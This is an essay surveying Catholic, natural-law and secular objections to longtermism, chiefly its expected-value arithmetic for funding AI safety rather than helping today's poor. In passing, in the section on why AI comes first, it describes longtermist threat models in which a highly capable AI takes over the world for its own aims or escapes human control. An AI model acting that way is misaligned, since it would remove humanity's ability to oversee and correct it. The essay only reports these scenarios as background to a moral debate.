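# Religious critiques of longtermism and expected-value reasoning about AI risk

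## The longtermist argument about AI risk and the premises its religious critics reject

Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is one of the chief moral priorities of people alive today. Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025) define it in roughly this way in *Essays on Longtermism*, and they consider a future of thousands or even millions of years. The view developed among philosophers at Oxford and in effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good. Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) and William MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* (2022) introduced it to general readers.

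Many longtermists think that work on the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) should be a high priority. In one argument for this view, they multiply a small change in the chance that humanity survives by the vast number of people who might live if it does. Catholic, other Christian and Jewish thinkers have objected to this reasoning or supplied doctrines that others can use to object to it, while some believers defend it.

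Strong longtermism holds that impact on the far future is the most important feature of what people do today. *The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill 2021) makes two claims about the most important present decisions: every option that is near-best overall is also near-best for the far future, and every such option does much more good in the far future than in the near future. The paper defines the far future as everything from about a century on. It discusses only how a society or a philanthropist spends money that could go to any cause, and which career a person chooses. It leaves open whether the claims also hold for having a child or for ordinary government policy. *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* (Greaves and Tarsney 2023) likewise describes the standard case for longtermism as one about a small set of risks and a small set of choices.

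Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, gives the usual definition of an existential risk: one that threatens the premature extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth, or the permanent and drastic loss of its potential for a good future. A permanent world tyranny would therefore count even if nobody died out. Descendants who were no longer biologically human need not count as a loss, because Bostrom sees no reason to think that the biological species is what matters.

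### The arithmetic and the donor's choice

The expected value of an option is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, summed over all the outcomes. A one-in-ten chance of saving fifty people has an expected value of five lives.

Riedener (2021), in *Existential risks from a Thomist Christian perspective*, works the sum for human survival before arguing, on quite different grounds, that Christians too should care a great deal about extinction. Suppose humanity lasts another billion years, with 10 billion people alive at any time, each living a very good life of 100 years. A billion years holds 10 million such lifespans end to end. The rest is multiplication:

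- Future lives: 10 billion × 10 million = 10¹⁷, or 100 million billion.
- One millionth of a percentage point, written as a probability: 10⁻⁸, or one in 100 million.
- Lives in expectation: 10¹⁷ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁹, or one billion.

For a utilitarian, who judges acts by the total welfare they produce, raising the probability of survival by that small amount is therefore as good as saving a billion people for certain.

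A donor could either save 1,000 poor people now, for certain, or lower the chance of human extinction by one millionth of a percentage point. On Riedener's figures, the second option is worth a million times as much as the first.

The example has some basis in published estimates. Greaves and MacAskill put the cost of saving a life with insecticide-treated bednets at about $4,000, so saving the thousand lives would cost about $4 million. They also estimate that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending on AI would cut the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.001 of a percentage point. Proportionally, $4 million would cut the risk by at least four millionths of a percentage point, more than the donor's second option offers.

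Nobody knows how many people will live in the future, but the result hardly depends on the number. Bostrom assumes a population of one billion instead of ten billion, which gives 10¹⁶ future lives and an expected value of 100 million lives. Greaves and MacAskill use three estimates. The largest, 10²⁴, relies on some chance of space settlement or of conscious digital minds, and the smallest, 10¹⁴, assumes that humanity stays on Earth for about a million years. Even the smallest makes the donor's second option worth a million lives. The two options are equal at 100 billion future lives, or about a thousand years at Riedener's population. Anyone who expects more future lives than that and accepts the rest of the reasoning has to prefer the second option. A critic who rejects the billion-year estimate therefore still has to dispute the reasoning, or the claim that a gift can change the odds at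 all.

### Why AI comes first

That last claim matters most for AI. Greaves and MacAskill compare three ways of protecting the far future by how many lives, or the equivalent in value, each $100 would save in expectation. Bednets, their benchmark for doing good in the present, save 0.025 lives per $100.

| $100 spent on | If 10²⁴ future lives | If 10¹⁸ | If 10¹⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
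| Preventing extinction-level pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| AI safety and policy | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |

AI is the only entry that beats bednets in every column, but it also has the least evidence behind it. Astronomers can count asteroids, but Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that there is no hard quantitative evidence for AI. They start from surveys in which experts put the probability of existential catastrophe at around 1 to 10 per cent, and cut this to 0.1 per cent to be cautious. They then suppose that $1 billion would avert the catastrophe in at least 1 per cent of the cases where it would otherwise happen, a figure that is simply their judgement. If both the risk and the share averted were 0.001 per cent, and the future held only 10¹⁴ lives, $100 would save 0.001 lives, fewer than if it were spent on bednets. They think it unreasonable to hold all three of these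 assumptions at once, but grant that the issue is contentious. They also say that neglectedness is crucial to their case, and they judged the field extremely neglected when they wrote in 2021. Estimates of the risk of AI catastrophe have continued to shift since then.

Longtermists have a second reason to focus on AI, unrelated to probabilities. Greaves and MacAskill describe two dangers. In one, a system far more capable than people takes over the world in pursuit of its own aims. In the other, a dictator uses such a system to make his rule permanent, and perhaps hands power to it before he dies. In both cases, a huge population of humans or conscious machines may well exist afterwards. Work on AI would then affect how good future lives are, whereas preventing extinction mostly affects whether there are any. Someone who sees no loss in people never being born can still care about how well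 future beings live.

Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) goes further by challenging Bostrom's rule of thumb that impartial altruists should maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe. It describes a case in which a strong world government would cut the risk of extinction from engineered pathogens from 1 per cent to zero, but would create an authoritarian order that made all future civilisation 5 per cent less valuable. Bostrom's rule favours the world government, although the expected value is higher without it (0.99 of the full value against 0.95). The paper also treats the arrival of AI that could match people across the board as one of the main moments at which values and distributions of power might become permanent. Religious critics who address only the fear of extinction will therefore miss a good part of what longtermists now defend.

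### The religious vocabulary

The religious critics are mainly Catholic, with some other Christian and Jewish voices, and they draw on natural law, Catholic social teaching, and casuistry. Natural law is the theory that people can learn by reason, from the nature God gave them, what is good for them and so what they ought to do. In the version held by the thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas, as Riedener describes it, God's plan is evident in human inclinations, such as those to stay alive, to have and raise children, and to know the truth about God. Catholic social teaching is what popes and church councils have taught about society since 1891. It rests on human dignity, the common good, solidarity, and subsidiarity, the principle that larger bodies should not take over what smaller ones can do for themselves. Much of it comes in encyclicals, formal letters from a pope to the bishops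 and often to the whole Church or the whole world. Casuistry is a method of reasoning about hard cases by comparing them with cases whose answer is already clear and asking which differences matter. It had a poor reputation for centuries because its practitioners could seem able to excuse almost anything.

### Four premises

A donor who reasons her way to the second option, and who would follow the sum wherever it led, relies on four premises:

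1. Future people count equally with present people.
2. Benefits add up across persons, so that one can speak of a total.
3. One should choose the option with the highest expected value, even when the probability of success is tiny.
4. No act is excluded in advance, however wrong it may seem.

Longtermists have stated many of these premises openly. In *Global Priority Setting and Existential Risk*, Beckstead bases his case on the premises that it is important that people exist in the future, that further periods of human flourishing are not worth less once there have been many, that future benefits should not be discounted, and that we should maximise expected value in one-off gambles with low probabilities and high stakes. He concludes that reducing existential risk is probably more urgent than even the most cost-effective health programmes in poor countries.

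The first premise, equal counting, contains two claims. Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley hold in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking* that the moral importance of an event does not depend on when it happens. Bostrom assumes this and also that a life's value does not depend on whether the person already exists or will exist only because of someone's choice. A person can accept the first claim and reject the second. They might think, for example, that poisoning a child's water is as bad in the year 3000 as today, but that nobody is wronged if the child is never conceived. Riedener suspects that Christian charity has more to do with making people happy than with bringing happy people into existence.

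The donor's calculation fails without the second claim. If only people now alive count, and there are at most 10 billion of them, lowering the risk by one in 100 million saves at most 100 lives in expectation, fewer than the thousand the donor could save for certain. Discounting future lives by 1 per cent a year has a similar effect, because it reduces Riedener's 10¹⁷ lives to the equivalent of about 10 billion. Greaves and MacAskill accept that even a modest discount of this kind defeats their argument, though they note that almost all moral philosophers reject one. The religious objection to counting lives equally comes from the order of charity, Aquinas's doctrine that one owes more love to some people than to others, and from the preferential option for the poor, the Catholic principle that the needs of the poor should come first in personal and social choices.

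Bostrom's framework adds up value across people, so two similar lives have twice the value of one. Someone who refuses to add will instead compare people one by one. Each of the thousand poor people stands to lose a whole life, while each person whom the second option might benefit has only a one-in-100-million stake in it. On this view, no number of such stakes amounts to a claim as strong as that of a single one of the thousand. Greaves and MacAskill reply that the same reasoning would rule out duties that people plainly have. A Briton deciding whether to fight in the Second World War made only a tiny difference to any particular other person, as does someone deciding whether to vote, yet some such people plainly had a duty to act. The reply is fair, but Greaves and MacAskill concede that none of their examples requires anyone to give up the chance of saving many identified people, as the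 donor's choice does. Two religious objections bear on the premise that value adds up across people. The new natural law theory of Germain Grisez, John Finnis and Joseph Boyle denies that basic human goods have a common measure by which to total them, and many religious writers hold that human dignity gives each person a worth that cannot be treated as a quantity.

**Maximising expected value at tiny odds.** The donor who chooses the second option lets a thousand people die and, in all but one case in 100 million, changes nothing. Greaves and MacAskill count this reliance on tiny probabilities among the most plausible ways their argument might fail, and they defend it only tentatively. Religious critics object that acting well under uncertainty takes prudence, or precaution, rather than maximising expected value. Some Christians, however, embrace the premise, with Pascal's wager as their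 precedent.

Premise 4, that no act is excluded, plays no part in the donor's choice, because nobody forbids either gift. It matters in a case Riedener imagines, where killing an innocent scientist would reduce the risk of extinction. Since the killing would take one life and save a billion in expectation, a utilitarian presumably ought to kill. But under the doctrine of moral absolutes, no consequence can override certain prohibitions, and Riedener quotes Aquinas's remark that some actions "are evil, whatever their result may be".

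Greaves and MacAskill don't rely on premise 4. Most of their paper concerns which options are better. To reach what one ought to do, they add that when the stakes are very high, no serious moral prohibition stands in the way and the personal sacrifice is comparatively minor, one ought to choose a near-best option. They allow that some acts, such as torture, may always be wrong. They also deny that the long-run benefits of the French Revolution would justify the guillotine, partly because there is almost always another way to secure a similar amount of long-term good. For the gravest acts they find "absolutism or near-absolutism" more plausible, which is less strict than the Catholic position. Still, a believer who objects only to premise 4 has no reason yet to stop Greaves and MacAskill's donor from choosing the second option.

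Some religious critics also object that longtermism is a substitute for religious hope, in which a vast and happy future that people must secure for themselves takes the place of salvation. This objection does not dispute any of the four premises. A critic could accept every step of the arithmetic and still think that the donor had misunderstood the purpose of human history.

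## The poor of today against the people of the far future

The donor who picks the second option leaves a thousand poor people to die for the sake of people who may never exist. The Catholic doctrine of the preferential option for the poor seems to fit her case closely. The Latin American bishops who adopted the phrase explained that to opt for the poor is to take up their cause. "Option" does not mean that helping the poor is optional, as English readers might assume.

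### From Medellín to Leo XIV

Those bishops met at Medellín in Colombia in 1968 and at Puebla in Mexico in 1979. Surlis, in *Option for the Poor*, credits Medellín with the first formal statement of the commitment. Afterwards, poor communities began to organise, and people with a stake in the existing order responded with torture, murder and exile. At Puebla the bishops reaffirmed the commitment, called on the whole Church to convert to it, and promised to denounce the mechanisms that produce poverty. Their list of the poor included indigenous peoples, peasants, workers, the unemployed, children and the elderly.

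The preferential option for the poor is closely associated with liberation theology, a Latin American movement that reads the gospel as a message about freeing people from oppression. John Paul II saw both value and danger in that movement, but he made the option part of papal teaching. In *Sollicitudo rei socialis* (1987), an encyclical on economic development, he called it "a special form of primacy in the exercise of Christian charity". He applied it to how people own and use goods, and he told the leaders of nations to give priority to growing poverty. This love, he wrote, has to reach people who are hungry or homeless or cannot see a doctor, and most of all "those without hope of a better future", by which he meant the future of people already alive.

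In *Dilexi te* (2025), an exhortation on love for the poor that Pope Francis had begun, Leo XIV insists that the dignity of every person "must be respected today, not tomorrow". He is arguing with economists who tell the poor to wait for market forces to help them. The donor's thousand are in a worse position, since waiting would bring them nothing. Leo returned to the doctrine in *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), his encyclical on artificial intelligence, where he writes that social justice requires people to look at communities "starting with the most vulnerable", such as the poor, migrants, refugees, displaced people and victims of violence.

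None of these passages is about longtermism, and most are older than the word, so applying them to the donor's choice goes beyond what the popes and bishops wrote. How they apply also depends on whether the option gives extra weight to the interests of the poor, gives them strict priority, or is a standpoint from which to judge.

### What the objection is aimed at

Among longtermist texts, the doctrine conflicts most sharply with a few sentences in Nick Beckstead's 2013 doctoral thesis. Beckstead found it plausible that saving a life in a rich country matters substantially more than saving one in a poor country. He reasoned that people in rich countries are generally more innovative and productive, and so do more for later generations. The philosopher Alice Crary, who attacks longtermism on secular grounds in *The toxic ideology of longtermism* (2023), cites the passage as a sign of a racist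 strain in longtermist thinking. She also reports that Beckstead later added a note denying that lives in rich countries are intrinsically more valuable and saying that public health work should generally put worse-off countries first.

The note answers part of the complaint by removing any suggestion that a rich person is worth more, and a Catholic would welcome the advice on public health. But the option for the poor concerns whom one helps, and ranking people by their usefulness to posterity can put the rich first even if every life has the same intrinsic worth. If the money would save equal numbers in both places, the reasoning in the thesis favors the rich country. It favors poor countries only because saving lives there costs so much less.

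Leo XIV describes a Catholic version of the same reasoning and rejects it. Some people, he writes, think the Church wastes its time on the poor and should turn to those with money, power or professional training, who could help it find "real solutions". He calls this worldliness. His subject is pastoral work, not philanthropy, but as in Beckstead's passage, the poor lose priority because others are considered more useful.

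Crary also thinks longtermism turned effective altruism away from its early concern with poverty and farm animals. She reports that groups affiliated with the movement were directing more than $400 million a year by the early 2020s. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, estimated total pledges at $46 billion in 2021, and MacAskill put them at $30 billion in May 2022. Both estimates predate the bankruptcy of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that had been one of the movement's largest funders. Crary does not divide the totals between causes, so they don't measure how much the poor lost. Greaves and MacAskill use a figure of about $4,000 per life saved by bednets. At that rate, $400 million would save 100,000 people. The actual yearly loss would be lower, because some of the money did go to poverty work and the cheapest opportunities would run out.

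### If the option is an extra weight

The bishops of the United States wrote in 1986 that those with the greatest needs require the greatest response. One natural reading is that a benefit counts for more when it goes to a poor person. A longtermist can accept this without giving up anything else, because the extra weight is just another number in the sum. How large must that weight be for the donor's two gifts to have equal value, assuming for now that none of the future people are poor?

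| Future lives | Lives in expectation from the second option | Weight on each of the thousand that makes the gifts equal |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ | 1 million | 1,000 |
| 10¹⁶ | 100 million | 100,000 |
| 10¹⁷ | 1 billion | 1 million |
| 10²⁴ | 10 million billion | 10 trillion |

Even the smallest of these weights is hard to defend. Someone who holds that a poor person's life counts a thousand times as much must save one poor person rather than 999 people who are not poor. Leo XIV rules this out when he writes that God's preference for the poor "never indicates exclusivity or discrimination towards other groups". A plausible weight, such as two or ten, does not change the donor's choice under any of the four estimates.

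The objection weakens further if some of the future people are poor, because the extra weight then applies to them too. On the 10¹⁷ estimate, if just one in a million of the people saved in expectation is poor, that is 1,000 poor people, as many as the donor could save today. At that share or above, no weight, however large, can favour the gift to today's poor. The longtermist may even argue that the doctrine supports her view, since most poor people may be yet to come and anyone who cares about the poor should care about them.

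This reply has a weakness, because preventing extinction relieves nobody's poverty. It allows people to be born, some of them into poverty. The bishops at Medellín and Puebla wanted to end needs that people already had, and a person who is never conceived has no hunger to relieve. If the option gives more weight to meeting needs, it doesn't follow that it gives more weight to creating people who have them. The reply works better for the other half of the longtermist case for AI work, which concerns the quality of future lives. If a dictator with advanced AI could keep a large population poor for centuries, those people would exist either way, and preventing their poverty would be a service to the poor in the ordinary sense. A Catholic who accepts the weight reading then has some reason to care about that danger, though the problem of its tiny probability remains.

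### If the option is a strict priority

The priest and economist Albino Barrera gives the strictest version in *Catholic Social Thought's Order of Charity and Balancing Clashing Sustainable Development Goals* (2025). He writes about climate change and does not mention longtermism, but he does say where future generations stand in the queue. His example is a finance minister in a poor country who can pay for health and fuel subsidies or for a sea wall, but not for both. Barrera sorts the claims on a community into three groups:

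1. the destitute, until they have enough to live on;
2. the rest of the present population;
3. future generations, and the care of the earth.

The order is binding whenever money is short. Barrera supports it with the option for the poor, which makes a duty stronger in proportion to the need, and with the old Christian principle that a threat to life overrides other claims, so that a starving person may use what belongs to someone else. He also appeals to the dignity of each human life. Once a group reaches its threshold of sufficiency, the next group's claim takes effect. Barrera admits that nobody has yet worked out the thresholds and asks statisticians to help.

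The donor must save the thousand, however large the future is, because claims in the third group are never weighed against claims in the first.

The longtermist's best answer is that the two groups do not compete, because catastrophes strike the poor first. Barrera considers this answer for climate change and grants that extreme weather makes the poor poorer. He still thinks cutting emissions is an indirect way to help them and works only if many countries act together, so a dollar does more for the poor when spent on them directly. Both objections also apply to AI. The donor's gift would save at most 100 people now living, in expectation, and only some of them would be poor. A catastrophe that kills everybody also does not strike the poor first in any sense that matters. Longtermists give lower priority to the disasters that fall mainly on the poor, because those disasters leave many survivors.

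The strict reading goes too far. Barrera thinks much of the world is nowhere near the moral floor, and until it gets there, his order would stop spending on the future whenever budgets are tight. The minister would pay for the subsidies this year and every year after, and the wall would never be built. Poor people living on that coast in thirty years may drown as a result, so strict priority for the poor of today can mean abandoning the poor of tomorrow. Barrera softens his rule by noting that in practice governments serve all three groups at once. But he also says that splitting the budget does not escape the problem, because the poor always bear the cost of money spent elsewhere, and it is hard to hold both claims firmly.

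The papal texts don't go so far. John Paul II speaks of primacy and precedence, which gives the strict reading some support. But Leo XIV places the option in a list of standards for judging technology, alongside human dignity, the shared purpose of the earth's goods, care for the natural world and peace, and he mentions responsibility "toward the poor and future generations" in a single phrase. *Dilexi te* opens with a story that is awkward for a strict rule. A woman pours costly oil on Jesus's head, and the disciples protest that she could have sold it and given the money to the poor. Jesus takes her side, although the disciples had the better argument if the poor come first without exception. Leo explains that she saw in Jesus a suffering man, so the story doesn't justify luxury.

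A narrower priority for the poor avoids these difficulties. The Canadian bishops wrote, in a statement that Surlis quotes, that "the needs of the poor take priority over the wants of the rich". This ranks needs above wants, and the survival of humanity is not a want. On this version, a society may fund work on AI risk as long as the money comes from its comforts and not from its poor. Paul VI had already asked the more fortunate to give up some of their rights for the sake of others. In *A theologian's response to anthropogenic existential risk*, a Catholic priest sympathetic to longtermism, who is writing a doctorate at Durham University, says he wants the Church to do more to protect humanity's future and hopes that a Christian imagination will help motivate the sacrifices this takes. The option for the poor adds the condition that these sacrifices should not fall on the poor.

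That helps more with public budgets than with the donor, who has one sum of money and two uses for it. She could ask why nobody richer is paying for the second use, but as long as nobody is, she still has to choose.

### If the option is a standpoint

Leo XIV also applies the option for the poor to how people judge questions, apart from how they divide money. He writes that "reality is best viewed from the sidelines" and that society needs to listen to the poor because poverty lets them recognise aspects of reality that others cannot see. He also takes up Francis's complaint about social policies made for the poor but never with them. On this reading, people should judge a question from the position of the poor, but the option does not determine their answer.

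Applied to the donor, it raises doubts about how the choice was framed. Experts supplied the probability of an AI catastrophe, two philosophers at Oxford supplied the share of it that a billion dollars would avert, and nobody consulted the thousand. People who have lived through famine, war or the arrival of somebody else's technology may well know things about disaster, and about the promises of powerful institutions, that a survey of AI researchers does not capture. Poor people might also rank lost work and surveillance above extinction among the dangers of AI.

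The standpoint reading has limits. Hardship gives nobody special knowledge of how likely a machine is to escape human control. The poor also have a stake in the survival of the world, and some of them might choose the second option if asked. If they did, the standpoint reading would give no grounds for objecting.

Longtermists can try to extend the standpoint to future people, as the most voiceless group of all. MacAskill presents longtermism as an extension of the movements for civil rights and women's suffrage, which won recognition for people without power. Leo's description of poverty may seem to support this extension, since it includes people who have no means of giving voice to their dignity. But his standpoint comes from closeness to the poor. He praises those who go to live among them, and he values almsgiving partly because the giver has to stop and look into another person's eyes.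 No one can do this with the people of the year 3000. Those who speak for them now are usually educated and well funded, and future people can't correct them, whereas a poor community can at least tell its self-appointed champions that they are wrong. This seems to me the strongest use of the doctrine against longtermism, although it is about who should be trusted and doesn't address the value of future lives.

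### Crary's secular version

Like the Catholic objector, Crary begins by complaining that longtermism draws attention away from present misery. Her main example is climate change. Ord writes that thirteen degrees of warming would be a calamity on an unprecedented scale but not an existential catastrophe, and MacAskill's best guess is that some people would survive fifteen. Both rank climate change below AI and engineered pathogens. Crary objects that warming is already killing and uprooting people, most of them in racialised and Indigenous groups that earlier injustices left exposed. A longtermist can answer, correctly, that an evil can be great even if another is worse, but a ranking exists to guide spending, and the causes at the bottom get less.

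Her deeper objection is to how effective altruists and longtermists measure well-being. They do so from a detached point of view so that they can compare it across countries, species and centuries. Crary argues that nobody can recognise an injustice from that point of view, because doing so takes knowledge of its history and of the social arrangements that sustain it. Some effective altruists reply that they can evaluate social movements too, using evidence from sociology and political theory. She answers that a method that must measure everything on one scale cannot incorporate such evidence. This step is the most open to doubt, since someone may know exactly how a people lost its land and still ask how many of them a given policy would help. Crary's objection works only if the two kinds of thinking are incompatible, and she relies on an earlier article for the full argument.

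Some effective altruists agree with Crary that helping the poor should take priority, but she rejects their reasoning. Peter Singer, whose work inspired the movement, suggests that helping people out of poverty is as likely as almost anything else to improve the long-run future, and will have been worth doing even if the present turns out not to be a turning point. Crary thinks his proposal keeps the movement's detached method and therefore still neglects the causes of poverty.

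On those causes Crary is close to the popes. The Puebla bishops called unjust structures a "social sin", and Leo XIV regards welfare projects as provisional responses while the structural causes remain. But she disagrees with the popes about charity. Leo says that the best help is a good job, but he still defends almsgiving because "it is always better at least to do something rather than nothing". Crary thinks that philanthropy of the effective altruist kind weakens the political movements that could change the structures, and that large private foundations spend money that voters should control. Her argument therefore gives the donor no particular reason to choose bednets over AI safety, since choosing bednets for their cost per life relies on the same method. Crary thinks the donor would do better to support people who are already organising against the conditions that put the thousand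 at risk.

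## New natural law theory: basic goods that cannot be added up

A longtermist who gives extra weight to the poor can still calculate a total, but the founders of new natural law theory deny that there is any total to calculate. Germain Grisez, an American philosopher, began working on the theory in the 1960s and developed it with Joseph Boyle and John Finnis, a legal philosopher at Oxford. They started from Aquinas but departed from him in several places.

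Their case against adding up goods developed from a dispute among Catholics. In 1973 the Jesuit theologian Richard McCormick gave a lecture defending what became known as proportionalism, the view that a harmful act can be right if it brings enough good in proportion to the harm. Grisez wrote a long reply for a book that never found a publisher, as Catholic Bridge's *Moral Absolutes vs. Utilitarianism/Consequentialism/Proportionalism* recounts. He gave the central argument in a short talk, *Choice and Consequentialism*, and published the version he stood by in *Against Consequentialism* (Grisez, 1978). He argues against deciding what is right by comparing the value of outcomes. He never mentions the expected value of the far future, so applying his argument to it below goes beyond his text.

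### The seven goods and the norms that go with them

Grisez, Boyle and Finnis (1987), in *Practical Principles, Moral Truth, and Ultimate Ends*, find the basic goods by asking people why they are doing something, and then why they want that. Someone enters a contest to win the prize, and wants the prize for the sake of something else. The questions end at a reason that needs no further reason. They find seven kinds:

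1. life, including health, safety and the handing on of life;
2. knowledge and aesthetic experience;
3. skill in work and play;
4. harmony with other people, such as friendship and peace;
5. inner peace, when feelings agree with one another and with judgement;
6. peace of conscience, when conduct agrees with judgement;
7. peace with God, the gods, or some other source of meaning beyond humanity.

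The list of basic goods has varied. Finnis, in *Natural Law and Natural Rights* (1980), lists play and aesthetic experience separately and counts practical reasonableness as a good. Wealth never appears, because people want it only for what it brings. Pleasure never appears either, which already separates the three from the classical utilitarians.

The list of basic goods is compatible with caring about the future. The first good includes the transmission of life, which extinction would end. The goods have "no proper names attached to them", so a stranger's health is a reason to act just as one's own is. Grisez and colleagues imagine human knowledge growing "perhaps for millions of years to come". They add that nobody can know what people may become until they become it, just as an engaged couple cannot foresee what their marriage will be like.

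Bad choices aim at basic goods too. A library patron finds a new novel on the reserve shelf, throws away the six-month waiting list attached to it and takes the book home. He wants something good, but his eagerness leads him to ignore the other readers. Grisez and colleagues hold that being morally good means being completely reasonable, which requires never letting feelings push any of the basic goods out of one's thinking.

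They draw more specific norms from this principle. One is fairness, which Grisez usually states as the Golden Rule. Another forbids choosing to destroy, damage or impede a basic good, whatever one hopes to gain by it. They relied partly on this norm in their case against nuclear deterrence. Neither norm requires anyone to produce as much good as possible. The three speak of "integral human fulfillment", but as an ideal that no human action can bring about.

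### The argument from free choice

Grisez and colleagues argue that different basic goods have no common measure, and that particular options have none either, even when they serve the same good. They admit that they had sometimes confused these two claims. If life and friendship had a common measure, they would either be the same kind of thing or reduce to something more basic, and then they would not both be basic. In the case of options, a holiday in the mountains and a holiday at the beach may appeal for the same reasons, such as rest and play, but each offers something the other lacks.

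The second claim rests on an argument from choice. Grisez (1977), in *Choice and Consequentialism*, sets it out roughly as follows:

1. A moral norm guides someone who could choose otherwise. If she cannot choose the wrong option, telling her not to is pointless.
2. A person who chooses for reasons chooses an option because of the good it promises.
3. Suppose the goods can be measured, and option A promises more than option B. Then she has every reason for A that she has for B, and a further reason besides.
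4. No reason remains to choose B, so B drops out and she has nothing to choose between.
5. So where she does face a choice, neither option promises more good overall, and "choose the greater good" gives her no guidance.

Grisez says that the argument doesn't presuppose free will, only the ordinary experience of deliberating.

The obvious objection is weakness of will, since people often know what is better and do something worse. Grisez (1983) gave two answers in *Christian Moral Principles*. One was that it is debatable whether anybody can deliberately follow a mere feeling without finding some reason for it. The other was that consequentialists offer their method for conflicts between reasons, so a choice made against all reason is irrelevant. Boyle, Grisez and Finnis (1990) withdrew the first answer and kept the second in *Incoherence and Consequentialism (or Proportionalism)*.

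They were replying to Robert McKim and Peter Simpson, whose example is close to the donor's choice. Jane, a utilitarian, can buy a second house or give the money to poor people abroad. She judges that giving would do more good, but she buys the house. If she is following an urge, Boyle and colleagues find nothing puzzling. But she may have a reason, such as family holidays that would bring her closer to her husband and children. The poor would not gain that benefit from her gift, so Boyle and colleagues call the two goods "simply different" and deny that the gift is, without qualification, the greater good.

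The third step is the doubtful one. Boyle and colleagues say that, by the logic of measurement, the greater good includes whatever it is greater than. Ten dollars does include five, but Jane may judge that relieving a famine matters far more than closer family ties while seeing that famine relief doesn't contain them. She then has a weaker reason to choose the house and can wrongly act on it. The argument shows that when people really are torn, neither option contains all the good of the other, but it doesn't show that nobody can rank them. It works better against a strict utilitarian, who holds that both options offer different amounts of the same thing, welfare, though even she can point out that the welfare goes to different people.

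Grisez also argues from theology. Christians believe that God permits evil only to draw good from it. Grisez reasons that if the best overall result made an act right, a Christian could adopt the rule "If in doubt about what is right, try anything", since whatever she managed to do would fit into God's plan. A consequentialist can reject this rule by replying that people have to judge by what they can foresee. But that reply doesn't refute Grisez's conclusion that people are not responsible for how things go "generally and in the long run", because only God knows that. This conclusion bears more directly on longtermism than anything else he wrote, though a believer could accept it and still think herself responsible for the dangers she can see.

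### The step in the longtermist's sum that it blocks

Grisez could accept the donor's calculation of a billion lives in expectation. He would object when the longtermist treats those lives as an amount of good that can be compared on a single scale with everything else the donor could do with the money, and concludes that she ought to choose the larger amount.

He accepts much of cost-benefit analysis. Someone who has a fixed objective and knows the cost of each way to reach it can properly call one way the best, as a driver in a hurry can call one road to New York the best. A foundation that has already decided to guard against human extinction could therefore compare work on asteroids, pandemics and AI by how much risk each dollar removes. But it could not use those figures to show that guarding against extinction is better than buying bednets.

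The objection is stronger against longtermist claims about the quality of the future. In its world government example, Forethought assumes that authoritarian rule would make later civilisation 5 per cent less valuable. Reaching that figure requires putting survival, knowledge, friendship and peace of conscience on a single scale, and no such scale exists if the first of the two claims about measurement is right.

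Longtermists can respond that things can be compared without a common unit, as the philosopher Ruth Chang has argued. Music and painting share no unit, yet Mozart was plainly a greater artist than a talentless painter. Chang also thinks that two things may be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal.

Chang's point weakens Grisez's case. *Christian Moral Principles* rejects even rough estimates of greater and lesser good, on the ground that nobody can estimate without first knowing how one might measure. The Mozart example suggests that people can make rough estimates without knowing this.

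It helps the longtermist less when probabilities are tiny. If the donor could save either the thousand or humanity for certain, she would only need to know which matters more. But her second option has only a one in 100 million chance of saving humanity, so she needs to know whether humanity's survival is worth more than 100 million times as much as the lives of the thousand. Knowing that it is far more valuable is not enough. Decision theorists can build a numerical scale of value from a person's preferences among gambles, but only if she can rank every pair of gambles, and whether she can is the point in dispute.

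### Lives against lives

The longtermist may reply that she can use lives as a common unit, since each life counts equally. The claim about different kinds of good doesn't apply when both gifts protect the same good, so the objection then depends entirely on the second claim, about particular options.

Everybody agrees that saving Anna and Ben is better than saving Anna alone if a rescuer can do either just as easily, because saving both includes saving Anna. Grisez accepts such comparisons and denies only that they are moral judgements, since no reason remains for saving Anna alone. But neither of the donor's options includes the other, and the survival of humanity would not save the thousand from dying this year. The two gifts also serve life in different ways, since the first keeps living people alive and the second mostly allows new people to be born. Each therefore has an appeal that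 the other lacks, which is all the second claim requires.

The theory may treat options as incomparable too easily. In a discussion published in University at Buffalo's *Interdisciplinary Activities*, the philosophers Kershnar and Hershenov object that on this theory half a minute's chat in a coffee house is no worse, as an instance of sociability, than a lifelong friendship. The chat does offer something the friendship doesn't, a moment with that particular stranger, but that is no reason to call the two incomparable. They suggest that new natural lawyers could concede the point and say only that such comparisons are very hard to make. This would weaken the theory's objection to longtermism, because longtermists make hard comparisons under uncertainty all the time. Koons, who prefers an older Thomist account of the good, also rejects extending incommensurability to instances of a single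 good.

This is the weakest part of the theory. The first claim doesn't apply to a longtermist who counts only lives and ignores every other good. The second shows that one group's survival doesn't include the other's, but it doesn't show that a group's larger size is no reason to prefer its survival. Some natural lawyers also reject the first claim, and Shea (2022) describes a continuing dispute among them over whether the basic goods can be compared or ranked. In *On Not Saying More Than We Know*, Chappell (2020), who once defended a version of the new theory, reports moving away from it and from moral theories of that kind altogether.

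### Budgets, triage and coffee

Critics ask how anyone can draw up a budget if goods have no common measure. In *Critique of the Proportionalist Method of Moral Judgment*, a chapter of his 1983 book, Grisez answers that everyday weighing either is technical, like choosing which road to take, or applies a moral norm that the person already accepts. For example, a mother who believes she should divide her estate equally uses that norm to compare several ways of doing so, and settles on the least uneven.

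Triage fits this account fairly well. A doctor with ten beds and thirty patients who wants to save as many as she can is reasoning about means. Whether she should have that aim, instead of treating people in order of arrival, is a question of fairness. Before anyone knows who will need a bed, the patients could reasonably want the rule that gives each of them the best chance.

Rescue is a harder case. The legal scholar R. George Wright argued that, on this theory, nobody has a conclusive reason to leave a cup of coffee to save another person's life. Robert George (1992), a defender of the theory, responded to this charge in *Does the 'Incommensurability Thesis' Imperil Common Sense Moral Judgments?*. Under the norms already described, the coffee drinker acts unfairly if he stays in his chair, because he would want to be rescued if he were the one in danger, and this judgment does not require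 a common measure of refreshment and life.

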